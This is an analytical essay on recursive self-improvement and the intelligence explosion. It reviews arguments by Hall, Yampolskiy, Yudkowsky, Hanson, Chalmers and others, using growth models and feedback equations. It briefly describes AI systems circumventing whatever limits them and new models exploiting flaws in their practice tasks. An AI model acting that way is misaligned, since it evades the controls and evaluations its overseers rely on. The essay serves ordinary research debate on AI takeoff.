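One piece of evidence against universality is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. There is also a theoretical argument that a system needs built-in assumptions about what it is likely to find in order to learn quickly, and the stronger these are, the less it can learn outside the area they fit. AM's heuristics were assumptions of this kind. Hall adds that programs that build structures by search find it increasingly hard to progress, because every addition enlarges the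 space of possible next steps. He sees the same limit in genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection.

But evolution faces that problem too, and Hall observes that by this reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. He thinks the best counterexample is the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions and die, but the community tries many assumptions and eventually replaces those that fail. Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. A machine that matched a human could run as a whole community of such machines, so it would be universal too.

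The example supports a weaker conclusion than Hall draws from it. Science has not yet hit a ceiling, but that doesn't prove there isn't one, and the work of Bloom and colleagues suggests that steady progress has needed more and more researchers. The example is still useful for asking what has to change, because human brains have changed very little since modern science began, while methods, instruments and institutions have changed enormously, often because of earlier discoveries.

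Hall did not expect a sudden takeoff. He argued that unlimited improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and that communities take time to develop theories and turn them into working software. He also expected early human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then one of the weakest areas of AI. It has since become one of the strongest, which removes only one of his reasons for expecting a slow start.

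### Yampolskiy's three levels

Yampolskiy distinguishes three kinds of change that the debate over the bootstrap fallacy often blurs. *Self-modification* changes a program's code without making it better at anything, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. *Self-improvement* tunes a program to do its job better without changing its basic method, and usually runs into diminishing returns. *Recursive self-improvement* repeatedly replaces the method with a fundamentally different one, and each version is better than the last at producing the next. Inventing a faster kind of memory would count as this third kind, but just buying more memory would not. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

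He also describes a truly recursive system as one that escapes diminishing returns. This makes it true by definition that recursive self-improvement leads to sustained gains, but it leaves open whether any particular way of rewriting a program would count as truly recursive.

Yampolskiy surveys many possible limits, some much stronger than others. Physics limits computation, but he accepts that present systems are probably far below that limit. Some problems leave no room for improvement, either because they are already solved, like checkers, or because no algorithm can solve them. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a property such as high intelligence. This is a much bigger problem for blind search through all possible programs than for an engineer who designs a program for a purpose.

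Yampolskiy reports a result by Matt Mahoney that seems to count against self-improvement. If $P_1$ is the first program in a chain of self-improvements and $P_n$ is the $n$th, the information in $P_n$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Anyone with $P_1$ can recreate $P_n$ by running the chain and stopping at step $n$, so a full description of $P_n$ needs only $P_1$ and the number $n$. A million steps add about 20 bits. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

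However, this measure of information doesn't account for how long a result takes to compute, so it is a poor guide to ability. AlphaZero's training, a long computation from a short program, turned a beginner into a superhuman player. The bound also applies only to a closed system, and a program that runs experiments or reads test results takes in information from outside.

Yampolskiy's own attempt at an impossibility proof fails in a similar way. He argues that a program that can't solve a problem can't rewrite itself into one that can, because the rewriting would then count as part of the original program's solution. This argument, which would also prove that students can't learn, shows only that self-improvement adds nothing if what a program "can solve" already includes whatever it could solve after rewriting itself.

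The practical obstacles Yampolskiy lists are more convincing. Small bugs may build up from one generation to the next, and a system has to judge successors that may be more capable than its tests can measure. He also asks whether some code, such as the goals or the part that verifies changes, has to stay the same, but leaves the question open. EURISKO is slight evidence that some code might have to, since Lenat had to protect part of the program before he could trust the scores.

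Yampolskiy's example of a program that optimises other programs shows why freedom to rewrite the improver isn't enough for sustained gains. Running the optimiser on its own code might make it 20 per cent more efficient. A second pass might add 3 per cent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Each pass rewrites the program that carries out the next one, but an optimiser has to preserve what a program does, so each new version looks for the same savings as the last, only faster. EURISKO could change what it looked for, but most of the changes it tried were useless until Lenat gave it a better language for making them.

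## The claim that the improving process itself must be rewritten

Yudkowsky also recognised that a program can rewrite itself and soon run out of improvements, but he thought rewriting the improver would distinguish an intelligence explosion from all earlier progress. His argument has changed since 2002, and by 2022 one of his closest colleagues was relying much less on rewriting.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

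*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) introduced the terms "improver" and "content base". In *weak self-improvement*, the improver stays roughly constant. Yudkowsky's examples were evolution working on our ancestors' genes and human brains working on culture. Learning one thing makes it easier to learn the next, and Yudkowsky thought that culture had grown exponentially while brains stayed essentially the same.

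In *strong self-improvement*, the improver also becomes more intelligent, and Yudkowsky called an AI designed for this a *seed AI*. Suppose a seed AI rewrites the routine it uses to form concepts. This makes it think a little better, so it may be able to improve the same routine again. The second improvement doesn't guarantee a third. Yudkowsky expected these further gains to be small compared with what the programmers were adding if the AI had taken over only a few small components from them.

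Yudkowsky did not use the distinction to predict a particular speed of improvement. Human culture grew because brains that were already powerful kept working on it, whereas the improver in a seed AI would start out very weak, and programmers would do nearly all the work in the early stages. We therefore can't conclude from the history of culture that a seed AI would grow at least exponentially at first, or at most exponentially later. He called recursive self-improvement a consequence of building a seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

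Yudkowsky cared about whether each improvement would reveal enough new ones to reach the next step. He described four stages. In the first, the AI has a few rigid routines, like an optimising compiler, and soon uses them up. In the second, it searches more widely, but each further gain of the same size takes exponentially more computing power. In the third, it can always see plenty of small improvements, but only its programmers can open up new kinds. In the fourth, its own changes sometimes make it clever enough to see possibilities it couldn't see before. EURISKO seems not to have reached the fourth stage, since it found few good rules until Lenat redesigned its language. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew how intelligent an AI would have to be to keep going without its programmers.

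### Protected levels

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that becomes far more capable than anything around it within weeks or hours.

By then, Yudkowsky was calling the fixed improver a *protected level*, meaning the part of an optimising process that does the optimising and isn't changed by what it produces. Cats are far more complicated than the evolutionary cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced them, but they don't alter that cycle. Sex is an exception, because it added the mixing of genes to the cycle. Yudkowsky thought cells and DNA might be exceptions too, though he found them hard to classify. For human culture, the protected level is the brain. People who discover a better rule for reasoning can try to follow it, but they can't rebuild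 their brains around it.

Yudkowsky claimed that the part of a seed AI that does the optimising had to be open to change, not that everything had to be. The AI's machine code would be protected from change at first, and the laws of physics would always be fixed, but neither does the optimising. A processor carries out whatever instructions it receives and doesn't choose which improvement to try.

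Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" ranks the causes of human progress in five levels, each of which helps produce the ones below it.

| Level | In human history | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Natural selection, which designed the brain | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms | Developed over hundreds of millions of years, then roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
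| Metaknowledge | Methods such as science and professional specialisation | Grew and fed on itself, with occasional large insights |
| Knowledge | What people learned, including science and engineering | Grew roughly exponentially |
| Object level | What people made and did, such as building a bridge | Grew exponentially, at a rate that seems to have risen over the long run |

A chess program written by an advanced AI belongs at the bottom of the table. So does a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, but if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one in itself and change the cognitive level. It is then doing for its own mind what natural selection did for the brain. Yudkowsky regarded this as a new kind of feedback, different from inventing farming and using the extra food to support more inventors.

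### Why Yudkowsky expected a flat line or an explosion

Yudkowsky explained the effect of feedback with a bond. If a $100 bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, ten years bring in $100. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, at the same rate, the original $100 becomes $259. In symbols, feeding the output back in replaces growth that depends on time with growth that depends on what has already accumulated:

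$$y = f(t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y)$$

With $f(t) = mt$, the first equation gives a straight line. The second becomes $dy/dt = my$, whose solution is the exponential $y = e^{mt}$ if $y$ starts at 1.

He did not think that equations like these could describe a self-improving AI. He used them to explain why he did not expect past trends to continue, since the future would contain a feedback loop that the past did not. But the bond is an example of weak self-improvement. The savings grow while the interest rate stays at 10 per cent, so the improver is fixed. In a strong version, the interest rate would rise as the investor got richer.

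For an AI, Yudkowsky imagined a chain of such equations, from the cognitive level down to the object level, with the bottom joined back to the top. He expected such a loop either to go flat quickly or to explode. To see why, let $k$ be the average size of the further gain that each unit of improvement makes possible. If $k$ is below 1, the gains fade. A first gain of 20 per cent with $k = 0.2$ leads to another 4 per cent, then 0.8, and the total never passes 25 per cent. Near 1, a small change in $k$ has a large effect. The total is ten times the first gain when $k = 0.9$ but has no limit when $k = 1.1$. Yudkowsky thought smooth growth at a humanly familiar pace would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns", and he compared hitting it to flying through a keyhole.

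He also argued from history, claiming that constant natural selection had improved brains at a steady or slightly rising rate, and that constant brains had improved technology exponentially or faster. He saw no reasonable way for growth to stay modest if these processes fed into each other. He gave self-optimising compilers and EURISKO as examples of feedback loops in which improvement levelled off.

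Feedback alone doesn't force capability to either level off or explode. Suppose that capability $K$ starts at 1 and grows at the rate $0.1K^p$. If $p$ is above 1, $K$ becomes infinite in a finite time, and if $p$ is exactly 1, $K$ grows exponentially. For any $p$ between 0 and 1, $K$ keeps rising without levelling off or exploding. With $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, for example, it reaches 2.25 at time 10 and 36 at time 100.

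Yudkowsky could reply that what matters is how growth looks to people. If one unit of time is a minute, that last system improves 36-fold in under two hours, and nobody watching would call it gradual. But the argument would then depend on how long a cycle takes as well as on whether the improver changes.

One commenter on the 2008 posts raised a related doubt, thinking that negative feedback somewhere in the process could easily keep growth moderate. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, and another commenter pointed to absolute limits, such as the maximum amount of information that a channel can carry without errors. Yudkowsky replied that limits far above the human level would not save people from an explosion that stopped there. His reply answers the point about limits well, but it doesn't narrow the range of conditions under which growth would stay moderate.

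### A ten-cycle example

One commenter wanted to see equations "worked out with specific numbers" before accepting that an explosion was almost inevitable. Even a very small mathematical model separates the effect of rewriting the improver from other causes of growth.

Let $K$ be the size of the content base, starting at 1, and let each cycle add $0.1K$ times the improver's skill. A fixed improver has a skill of 1, so it adds $0.1K$. A rewritten improver has a skill equal to $K$, so it adds $0.1K^2$. In a third version, the improver is also rewritten, but the problems get harder in proportion to $K^3$, so it adds $0.1K^2/K^3$, or $0.1/K$.

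| Improver | Added in each cycle | $K$ after ten cycles | Growth during the tenth cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $0.1K$ | 2.59 | 10% |
| Rewritten | $0.1K^2$ | 6.13 | 43% |
| Rewritten, with difficulty growing as $K^3$ | $0.1/K$ | 1.75 | 3.5% |

The fixed improver grows exponentially, like the reinvested bond, so exponential growth doesn't require rewriting. The rewritten improver's growth rate rises from 10 per cent in the first cycle to 43 per cent in the tenth, and $K$ reaches about 16,000 after fifteen cycles. If change were continuous instead of in separate cycles, $K$ would follow the singular curve $10/(10 - t)$ described earlier.

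The third improver also gets better in every cycle, but its growth slows down even though rewriting helps it. A fixed improver facing the same difficulty would reach only 1.61. In general, if difficulty grows as $K^d$, this rewritten improver accelerates only when $d$ is below 1. At $d = 1$, it grows exponentially, like the fixed improver in the first row.

Acceleration also doesn't prove that the improver has been rewritten. Suppose that ideas are useful mainly in pairs, so that a content base of size $K$ offers opportunities in proportion to $K^2$. A fixed improver then adds $0.1K^2$ per cycle and reaches the same 6.13, so an observer couldn't tell from the growth curve alone whether the improver had been rewritten.

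Yudkowsky accepted much of this. In a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he wrote that exponential acceleration is possible "without anything meta", because knowledge can open up opportunities to find more knowledge. He said the speed of an optimising process depends on the quality of the improvements within reach, the resources available for finding them, and how efficiently the optimiser uses those resources. Only efficiency depends on the optimiser's own structure. Farming, for example, greatly increased the number of brains by feeding more people, but it didn't change how a brain works. Yudkowsky argued that if history looked like this without recursion, adding recursion should have a much larger effect. The third row of the table shows that this doesn't follow if the problems get harder quickly enough.

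### Baum's fixed top level

The AI researcher Eric Baum questioned the 2002 distinction in July 2006. He suggested that the top level of an intelligent system might contain very little knowledge and might never need to change. In his example, many small programs bid for the chance to act, and an auctioneer accepts the highest bid. The auctioneer is a short piece of fixed code that contains no knowledge of what the bidders are doing. Baum thought that even if someone could keep improving the auctioneer, improving the bidders instead would probably make the whole system just as intelligent. He suspected that animals had evolved in this way. In his account, even bacteria have a simple unit that picks the best available option, and animals later supplied it with better information.

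Yudkowsky replied that this had little to do with recursive self-improvement. He argued that an AI could apply its whole intelligence to improving itself, and that it didn't matter whether the useful changes were to its top level or lower down. This reply makes the claim narrower but easier to defend. A system with a fixed auctioneer can still improve itself strongly if the bidders do most of the thinking and can design better bidders. By the same reasoning, the small piece of code Lenat protected in EURISKO need not have limited the program, as long as the parts that generated ideas could change.

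Baum also doubted that weak and strong self-improvement were really different. Language let people pass on ways of thinking, such as proving theorems from axioms, and he argued that these discoveries improve intelligence itself. On this view, people have been rewriting the improving process through culture for thousands of years.

Yudkowsky accepted that much of our mental software might be cultural. But he compared cultural methods to instructions for pulling levers on a machine that people did not build. The instructions are useless without the machine, which is why Kanzi, a bonobo that learned some human communication, would not go to college. People also can't change the deeper parts of the machine, for example by running their neurons at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200. Yudkowsky thought that changes this deep would be the most powerful.

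The comparison with Kanzi shows that brain design matters a lot, but not that the design has to keep changing for progress to continue. Human brains stayed much the same while science grew. The example of faster neurons is about speed, and Yudkowsky added that better hardware alone would still imply Good's intelligence explosion. If changes of speed don't count as rewriting, then he conceded that an explosion can happen without rewriting.

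### Constant learning rules and constant wiring

In 2008, a commenter objected to Yudkowsky's phrase "constant brains", pointing out that adults grow some new brain cells and that blind people who read Braille use a larger area of the brain for their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he meant brains whose learning algorithms stay the same, even though their wiring changes. The commenter replied that nobody knew whether the brain had a fixed set of learning algorithms.

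Training a present-day neural network changes billions of weights but usually leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. In Yudkowsky's sense, this is a constant brain learning something, so AlphaZero would be weak self-improvement, though not by the test Luo and colleagues use for robots. An AI that invented a better learning algorithm and then used it on itself would count as strong self-improvement under either definition.

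Someone who says that an explosion needs the improver to change might therefore mean only that better-trained models have to take over the work. That is much easier than inventing a new learning algorithm in every cycle.

### Hanson and the older feedback loops

Hanson's doubts came from economic history. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its own tools to make better tools, keeps the results to itself, and hopes to improve so fast that it can take over most industries. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly. He thought no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

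Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users rather than a small team, even one with many big ideas.

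Yudkowsky answered that the mouse was not recursive enough. He guessed that computers might make people 10 per cent better at some tasks, including some work on computers, but people still had to do most of the work of improving the machines. He said things might have gone differently if every click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10 per cent was far too low. He also asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as "recursive", when many inventions had increased the range of things people could change.

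Hanson made the same objection to the five levels. He argued that almost anything new can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on which features a description picks out. Earlier kinds of growth had also created new ways to grow, so the question was how similar those cases were to an AI that could redesign itself. Yudkowsky replied that a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop couldn't be relied on to predict what the loop would do. He compared using such a description to applying the ordinary law for gases to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole.

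This is a good reason not to rely on old trends, but we can't tell from it what will replace them. Hanson had tried to derive a testable prediction from Yudkowsky's view. If changes to the improver matter most, he argued, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with innovations such as sex and writing. Yudkowsky rejected this reading, since an innovation's impact also depends on how many good improvements it brings within reach. He noted that even the effect of sex on the speed of evolution is hard to find in the fossil record. In their reprinted exchange, Hanson responded that if the theory couldn't be connected to the historical record, he hoped there was other data to connect it to.

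One commenter thought that computers had closed the loop long ago, because they already helped to design the next generation of computers and did more of the work each time. In this view, the main remaining change is that people will drop out of the loop, which will then run at full speed. Yudkowsky replied to such comments that only improvements people can reinvest in making better tools should count. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. He seems right about the mouse, but his reply makes the difference between past and future one of degree. The old loop was weak because it covered too little of the work, and it would get stronger as machines took over more of it, even if no machine ever edited its own code.

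Another commenter raised the problem of diminishing returns. Knowledge may help produce more knowledge when it spreads into new fields, but within one field, such as making faster chips, each equal step seems to take several times the resources of the last. An AI that concentrated on improving itself would then get only logarithmic returns. Later figures from Bloom and colleagues only partly fit this objection, because adding chip researchers kept progress exponential.

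Yudkowsky concluded from human evolution that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. He argued that natural selection had worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force, and that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size.

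That evidence is weaker than it looks. Commenters pointed out that conditions may have favoured intelligence unusually strongly for a while, and that some of the improvement may have come from larger brains rather than better designs. The evidence also covers only designs up to our own. In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky had accepted that evolution might have been searching near the bottom of the range of possible minds, where large gains are easy to find. He still expected an AI to make an enormous leap before such gains became hard to find, but the history of our species doesn't show how large that leap would be.

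### What was left of the argument by 2022

The seed AI that Yudkowsky had in mind would understand its own code. Deep learning instead produced networks with billions of weights that nobody could understand in this way. In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to critics who asked why MIRI had spent so much time on recursive self-improvement.

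Soares said the argument had been aimed at people who thought AI would never get far beyond human ability, or that economic growth would continue much as before once it did. In his view, self-improvement was a simple reason to expect otherwise, and the conclusion didn't depend on anyone building a seed AI. A commenter objected that this account made the argument sound too much like a debating point. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had announced around 2006 that it planned to build a seed AI. Soares had acknowledged that a seed AI was probably Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning took off.

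He also said that his own expectations no longer relied much on self-improvement. He thought an AI might become extremely dangerous before it understood itself well enough to make large improvements, and that a huge, opaque network would be harder to improve from within than a clean design. His best guess was still that self-modification would play some part, but he thought that he or Yudkowsky might have confused the threshold for self-improvement with another, such as whatever threshold humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its rapid rise suggested to him that something like foom could happen without any self-improvement.

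Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether there was an important threshold. In his view, $k$ passes 1 long before anything dramatic happens, and what matters is how long each round takes. If every unit of gain allows another 1.05 units, but each round takes a year, the yearly gain rises by only 5 per cent a year. Christiano expected AI to speed up research gradually, beginning with mediocre code that saved programmers some time.

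Christiano also criticised Yudkowsky's 2002 suggestion that a special sense for code, comparable to human vision, might let an AI outprogram people before it matched their general intelligence. He observed that real coding systems had learned to program with much the same styles and tools as people. This removes one reason to expect AI to become good at improving itself well before it is good at other work. It doesn't rule out a later intelligence explosion, and Christiano expected progress to accelerate.

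### Narrow and broad recursive self-improvement

By 2025 people often used "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI systems automate AI research. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, argued that this was a mistake, because Yudkowsky had used the term in 2008 to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it is running on. Such an AI might notice, for example, that its working memory is too small for research and enlarge it directly. Present-day models can't do this, because they have no special insight into their own workings. They might discover that they lose track of long tasks but be unable to identify which weights to change. Lermen expected automated research to consist mostly of selecting data, tuning settings and building better practice tasks, much as human researchers do.

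Lermen thought that this could still speed up AI development substantially, but that a very fast takeoff was less certain than with direct self-editing. The feedback would be slower, and the process might go off course. For instance, a new model could learn to exploit flaws in practice tasks that a less capable model had designed.

The warning about terms is useful, but direct access to the code doesn't guarantee an explosion. EURISKO had it and stalled, and in 2008 Yudkowsky allowed for both almost no progress and very fast progress. Direct access may not be the best way to improve a neural network. One commenter on Lermen's argument noted that progress had come from more computing power, research and experiments, and asked why editing models directly should work better. An AI also doesn't have to understand its weights to change its design. As someone pointed out in the 2022 discussion,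 an AI can train a version of itself with 80 per cent more neurons per layer, and nobody can do the equivalent with a human brain.

Another commenter proposed separate names for the two processes. In *introspective* self-improvement, an AI observes and modifies its own thinking. In *extrospective* self-improvement, AI systems do the research that people do now, and the system doing the research is separate from the one it improves. The commenter expected the distinction to become less clear, for example if AI systems learned to interpret and adjust their own networks.

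Whether self-improvement is extrospective is a separate question from whether the improver is fixed. If a group of AI researchers trains a better model and that model takes over the research, the improver has changed, even though no system edited itself. This meets Yudkowsky's 2002 definition of strong self-improvement, so automated AI research can be strong self-improvement without being recursive self-improvement in Lermen's sense.

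Most of the 2026 literature uses the broad sense. Genewein and colleagues note that the "self" is purely structural, meaning only that the improvement process feeds back into itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) sorts systems by what they improve and by how much people still take part. What they improve may be a system's behaviour in use, what it learns in training, the evaluator that decides what counts as better, or the whole research process.

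*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) focuses instead on what makes the changes. In SEAL, a model generates the material used to update its own weights. In GEPA, a separate optimiser revises the instructions of the system it is improving. The optimiser itself stays fixed unless something else changes it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea to a whole AI research operation, including the models, the processes for testing and training their successors, and possibly human researchers. Its model includes the gain in research productivity that better AI would bring if nothing held it back, and the fraction of that gain the organisation can realise. Suppose a new AI system could raise productivity by 50 per cent, but the people who check its results can handle only 40 per cent of the extra work. The real gain is then 20 per cent. Faster checking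 would strengthen the loop without any change to the AI system. The loop could also be strong with people heavily involved, provided they evaluated and used the AI's work efficiently.

Drawing the boundary this widely makes Yudkowsky's protected level harder to find, because an organisation can keep one part fixed while it changes another, and then swap them. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes an example from automated research on computer models of cells. A program proposed, built and tested candidate code for hours or days at a time, while its own software and the task stayed fixed. Follow-up work could then correct the scoring, add a dataset, or repair the search program and give it new abilities, so the improver could change over the month even though it was fixed during each search.

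## The premises philosophers found in the argument

It is hard to say which part of a system does the improving when the improver is a whole research organisation. In 2010, Chalmers avoided this problem by stating Good's argument in terms of what each system can design, regardless of how it works inside. He also numbered the premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion had to say which premise was false.

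### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon afterwards.
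3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon afterwards.

He calls these the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. Together they imply that there will be superintelligence. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades, so the conclusion is compatible with fairly slow progress.

Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban, a shortage of energy, or an AI+ that doesn't want successors. The term doesn't cover everything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Diminishing returns, for example, would make the amplification premise false rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention was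 most likely to stop the process.

He defends the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people could in principle emulate, and that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. Most of the later dispute has been about what happens after machines reach human-level intelligence.

The extension premise relies on people creating AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since parents have no easy way to improve it to have more intelligent children. Emulating a brain in software may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of the same brain would be no more intelligent. Chalmers considers ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution better candidates.

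### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise depends on the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let $I_n$ be the intelligence of the $n$th system in a chain, with its human designers at $I_0$. Let $D(I)$ be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence $I$ can create. The thesis is then

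$$\frac{D(I_n)}{D(I_{n-1})} \ge \frac{I_n}{I_{n-1}}$$

If every system creates the best successor it can, $D(I_n)$ is $I_{n+1}$ and $D(I_{n-1})$ is $I_n$. Each step is therefore at least as large, in proportion, as the one before. If people build a system 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, it can build another at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After $n$ steps, intelligence is at least $1.1^n$ times the human level, so 49 steps are enough for a hundredfold gain.

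If a hundredfold gain counts as superintelligence, Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for those 49 steps, and only within some class of systems that can keep producing successors of the same class. An upper limit beyond that point would not affect his argument.

This reasoning doesn't imply that the steps get quicker. At one step a year, the hundredfold gain takes 49 years, and at one a week it takes less than a year. To account for the speed, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains. Equal steps at equal intervals give only exponential growth. Ord shows that growth is singular only if the gains add up without limit while the times between generations have a finite sum.

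The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works for any ability if increases in that ability bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be one such ability, but an explosion in it would matter much less if it didn't also improve other abilities, such as doing science. This version therefore needs a further premise about which abilities increase together.

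The evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. Chalmers suggests that fairly small differences in design ability can have enormous results, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence that returns would hold up over dozens of steps. He also objects that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer, and it is doubtful that the machines he designed could design anything. Both criticisms seem right, which leaves the thesis a plausible guess about the first few steps.

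In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy quotes a more general objection from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. For example, a native speaker of Finnish may have no idea how to become better at learning languages. The formal version of the argument allows for this difference because it treats $D$ and $I$ as separate quantities and requires a link between them only for the ability that drives the loop. The link is most plausible if that ability is AI design itself.

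### Whether the method can stay the same

The extension premise allows for a fixed method but doesn't assume one. A company might train a model, then run the same learning algorithm for longer on more data, and repeat this every year. Chalmers thought people would soon be able to extend the learning process in this way and also to improve the algorithm, and his definition of "extendible" refers to improving the method. The premise also doesn't require the improver to be rewritten, because people can make whatever improvements are needed.

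AI has to take over the work only at the amplification step. Suppose instead that the company's staff keep running the same recipe on more data until they reach AI++. Each model is more intelligent than the last, but no model has created its successor, and progress depends on how fast the staff can get data and chips. The company would have superintelligence without an explosion of Good's kind. Chalmers makes a similar distinction in a footnote about evolution, where less intelligent creatures give rise to more intelligent ones through variation and selection, but he reserves the word "creation" for something more direct. If artificial evolution with a fixed selection rule reached AI++, it would do so in the same indirect way.

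Suppose that each model runs the recipe for the next one. It chooses the data, writes the practice problems and works out why earlier training runs failed. The recipe's rules can stay the same, but the proportionality thesis is true only if each model does these jobs better than the last. The improver therefore changes in every cycle. Faster chips alone wouldn't count, since Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate. The network architecture could stay the same, and he mentions a set of architectures as one way to define the class of systems for which the thesis holds.

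It is less clear that one method could work for the whole chain. The extension premise needs a method that succeeds once beyond the human level, while the amplification premise may need dozens of further successes. AlphaZero's method took it far past human players before its progress levelled off. If that happened in AI design, the designers would have to invent another method, and the proportionality thesis would amount to a claim that they always could. The argument leaves open whether the better designers it requires will also need better methods.

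### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Under the proportionality thesis, returns do not diminish, but the thesis does not specify how large they are or how soon they arrive. These are the central questions in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks what return an AI gets on *cognitive reinvestment*, which means using its intelligence to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds that can then do the same.

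His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of $k$ new neutrons by splitting uranium atoms. As with gains from self-improvement, the reaction keeps going only if $k$ is at least 1. Fermi's reactor had a $k$ of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

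The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the breakdown of fission products. For the neutrons that appear at once, called prompt neutrons, $k$ was only about 0.995, so the reaction could not grow until the late ones arrived. If $k$ had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. An AI's gains are like prompt neutrons if the system can reinvest them straight away, for example by rewriting its software or renting more processors, and like late neutrons if they depend on a new chip factory.

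Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If $k$ is below 1, progress fizzles out, perhaps because each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If $k$ is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy but people have some time to react, which is roughly what Hanson expected. If $k$ is well above 1 for prompt gains alone, an explosion follows. He stresses that he isn't arguing by analogy, since an intelligent system, unlike uranium slowed by a control rod, would look for ways around whatever was limiting it.

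In this paper, Yudkowsky no longer requires an AI to edit itself for the loop to be recursive. The AI can also reinvest by writing an entirely new AI, building a better chip factory or earning money to rent servers. He still expects rewriting the improver to bring the largest returns, because he ranks better-designed minds above larger or faster ones, and those above simply having more minds.

He also thought the loop could begin with a machine far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. He considered an optimising compiler too weak. But he also imagined an AI with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, studying computer science faster than any human and along many lines at once, and argued that if it couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guessed that the starting point was somewhere between the two.

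### Evidence from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky uses the evolution of the human brain as evidence about the size of the returns. In 2008 he argued that later improvements took no longer than earlier ones, and critics replied that selection for intelligence might have become much stronger. In the 2013 paper, he answers them with two arguments from biology.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments concerns brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. But as hominid brains became more efficient they also grew, until ours were about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better designs must therefore have made larger brains more worthwhile. This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns over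 that range, although Yudkowsky admits that we can learn very little from it about how large the returns were.

The other argument uses population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of $N$, which takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 770 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If each new improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, evolution should have slowed dramatically.

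However, the formula sets a minimum for gains in *fitness*, not for gains in thinking. If people competed mainly by outwitting each other, a tiny cognitive advantage could have led to many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen when everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, but doubts that it explains the whole record.

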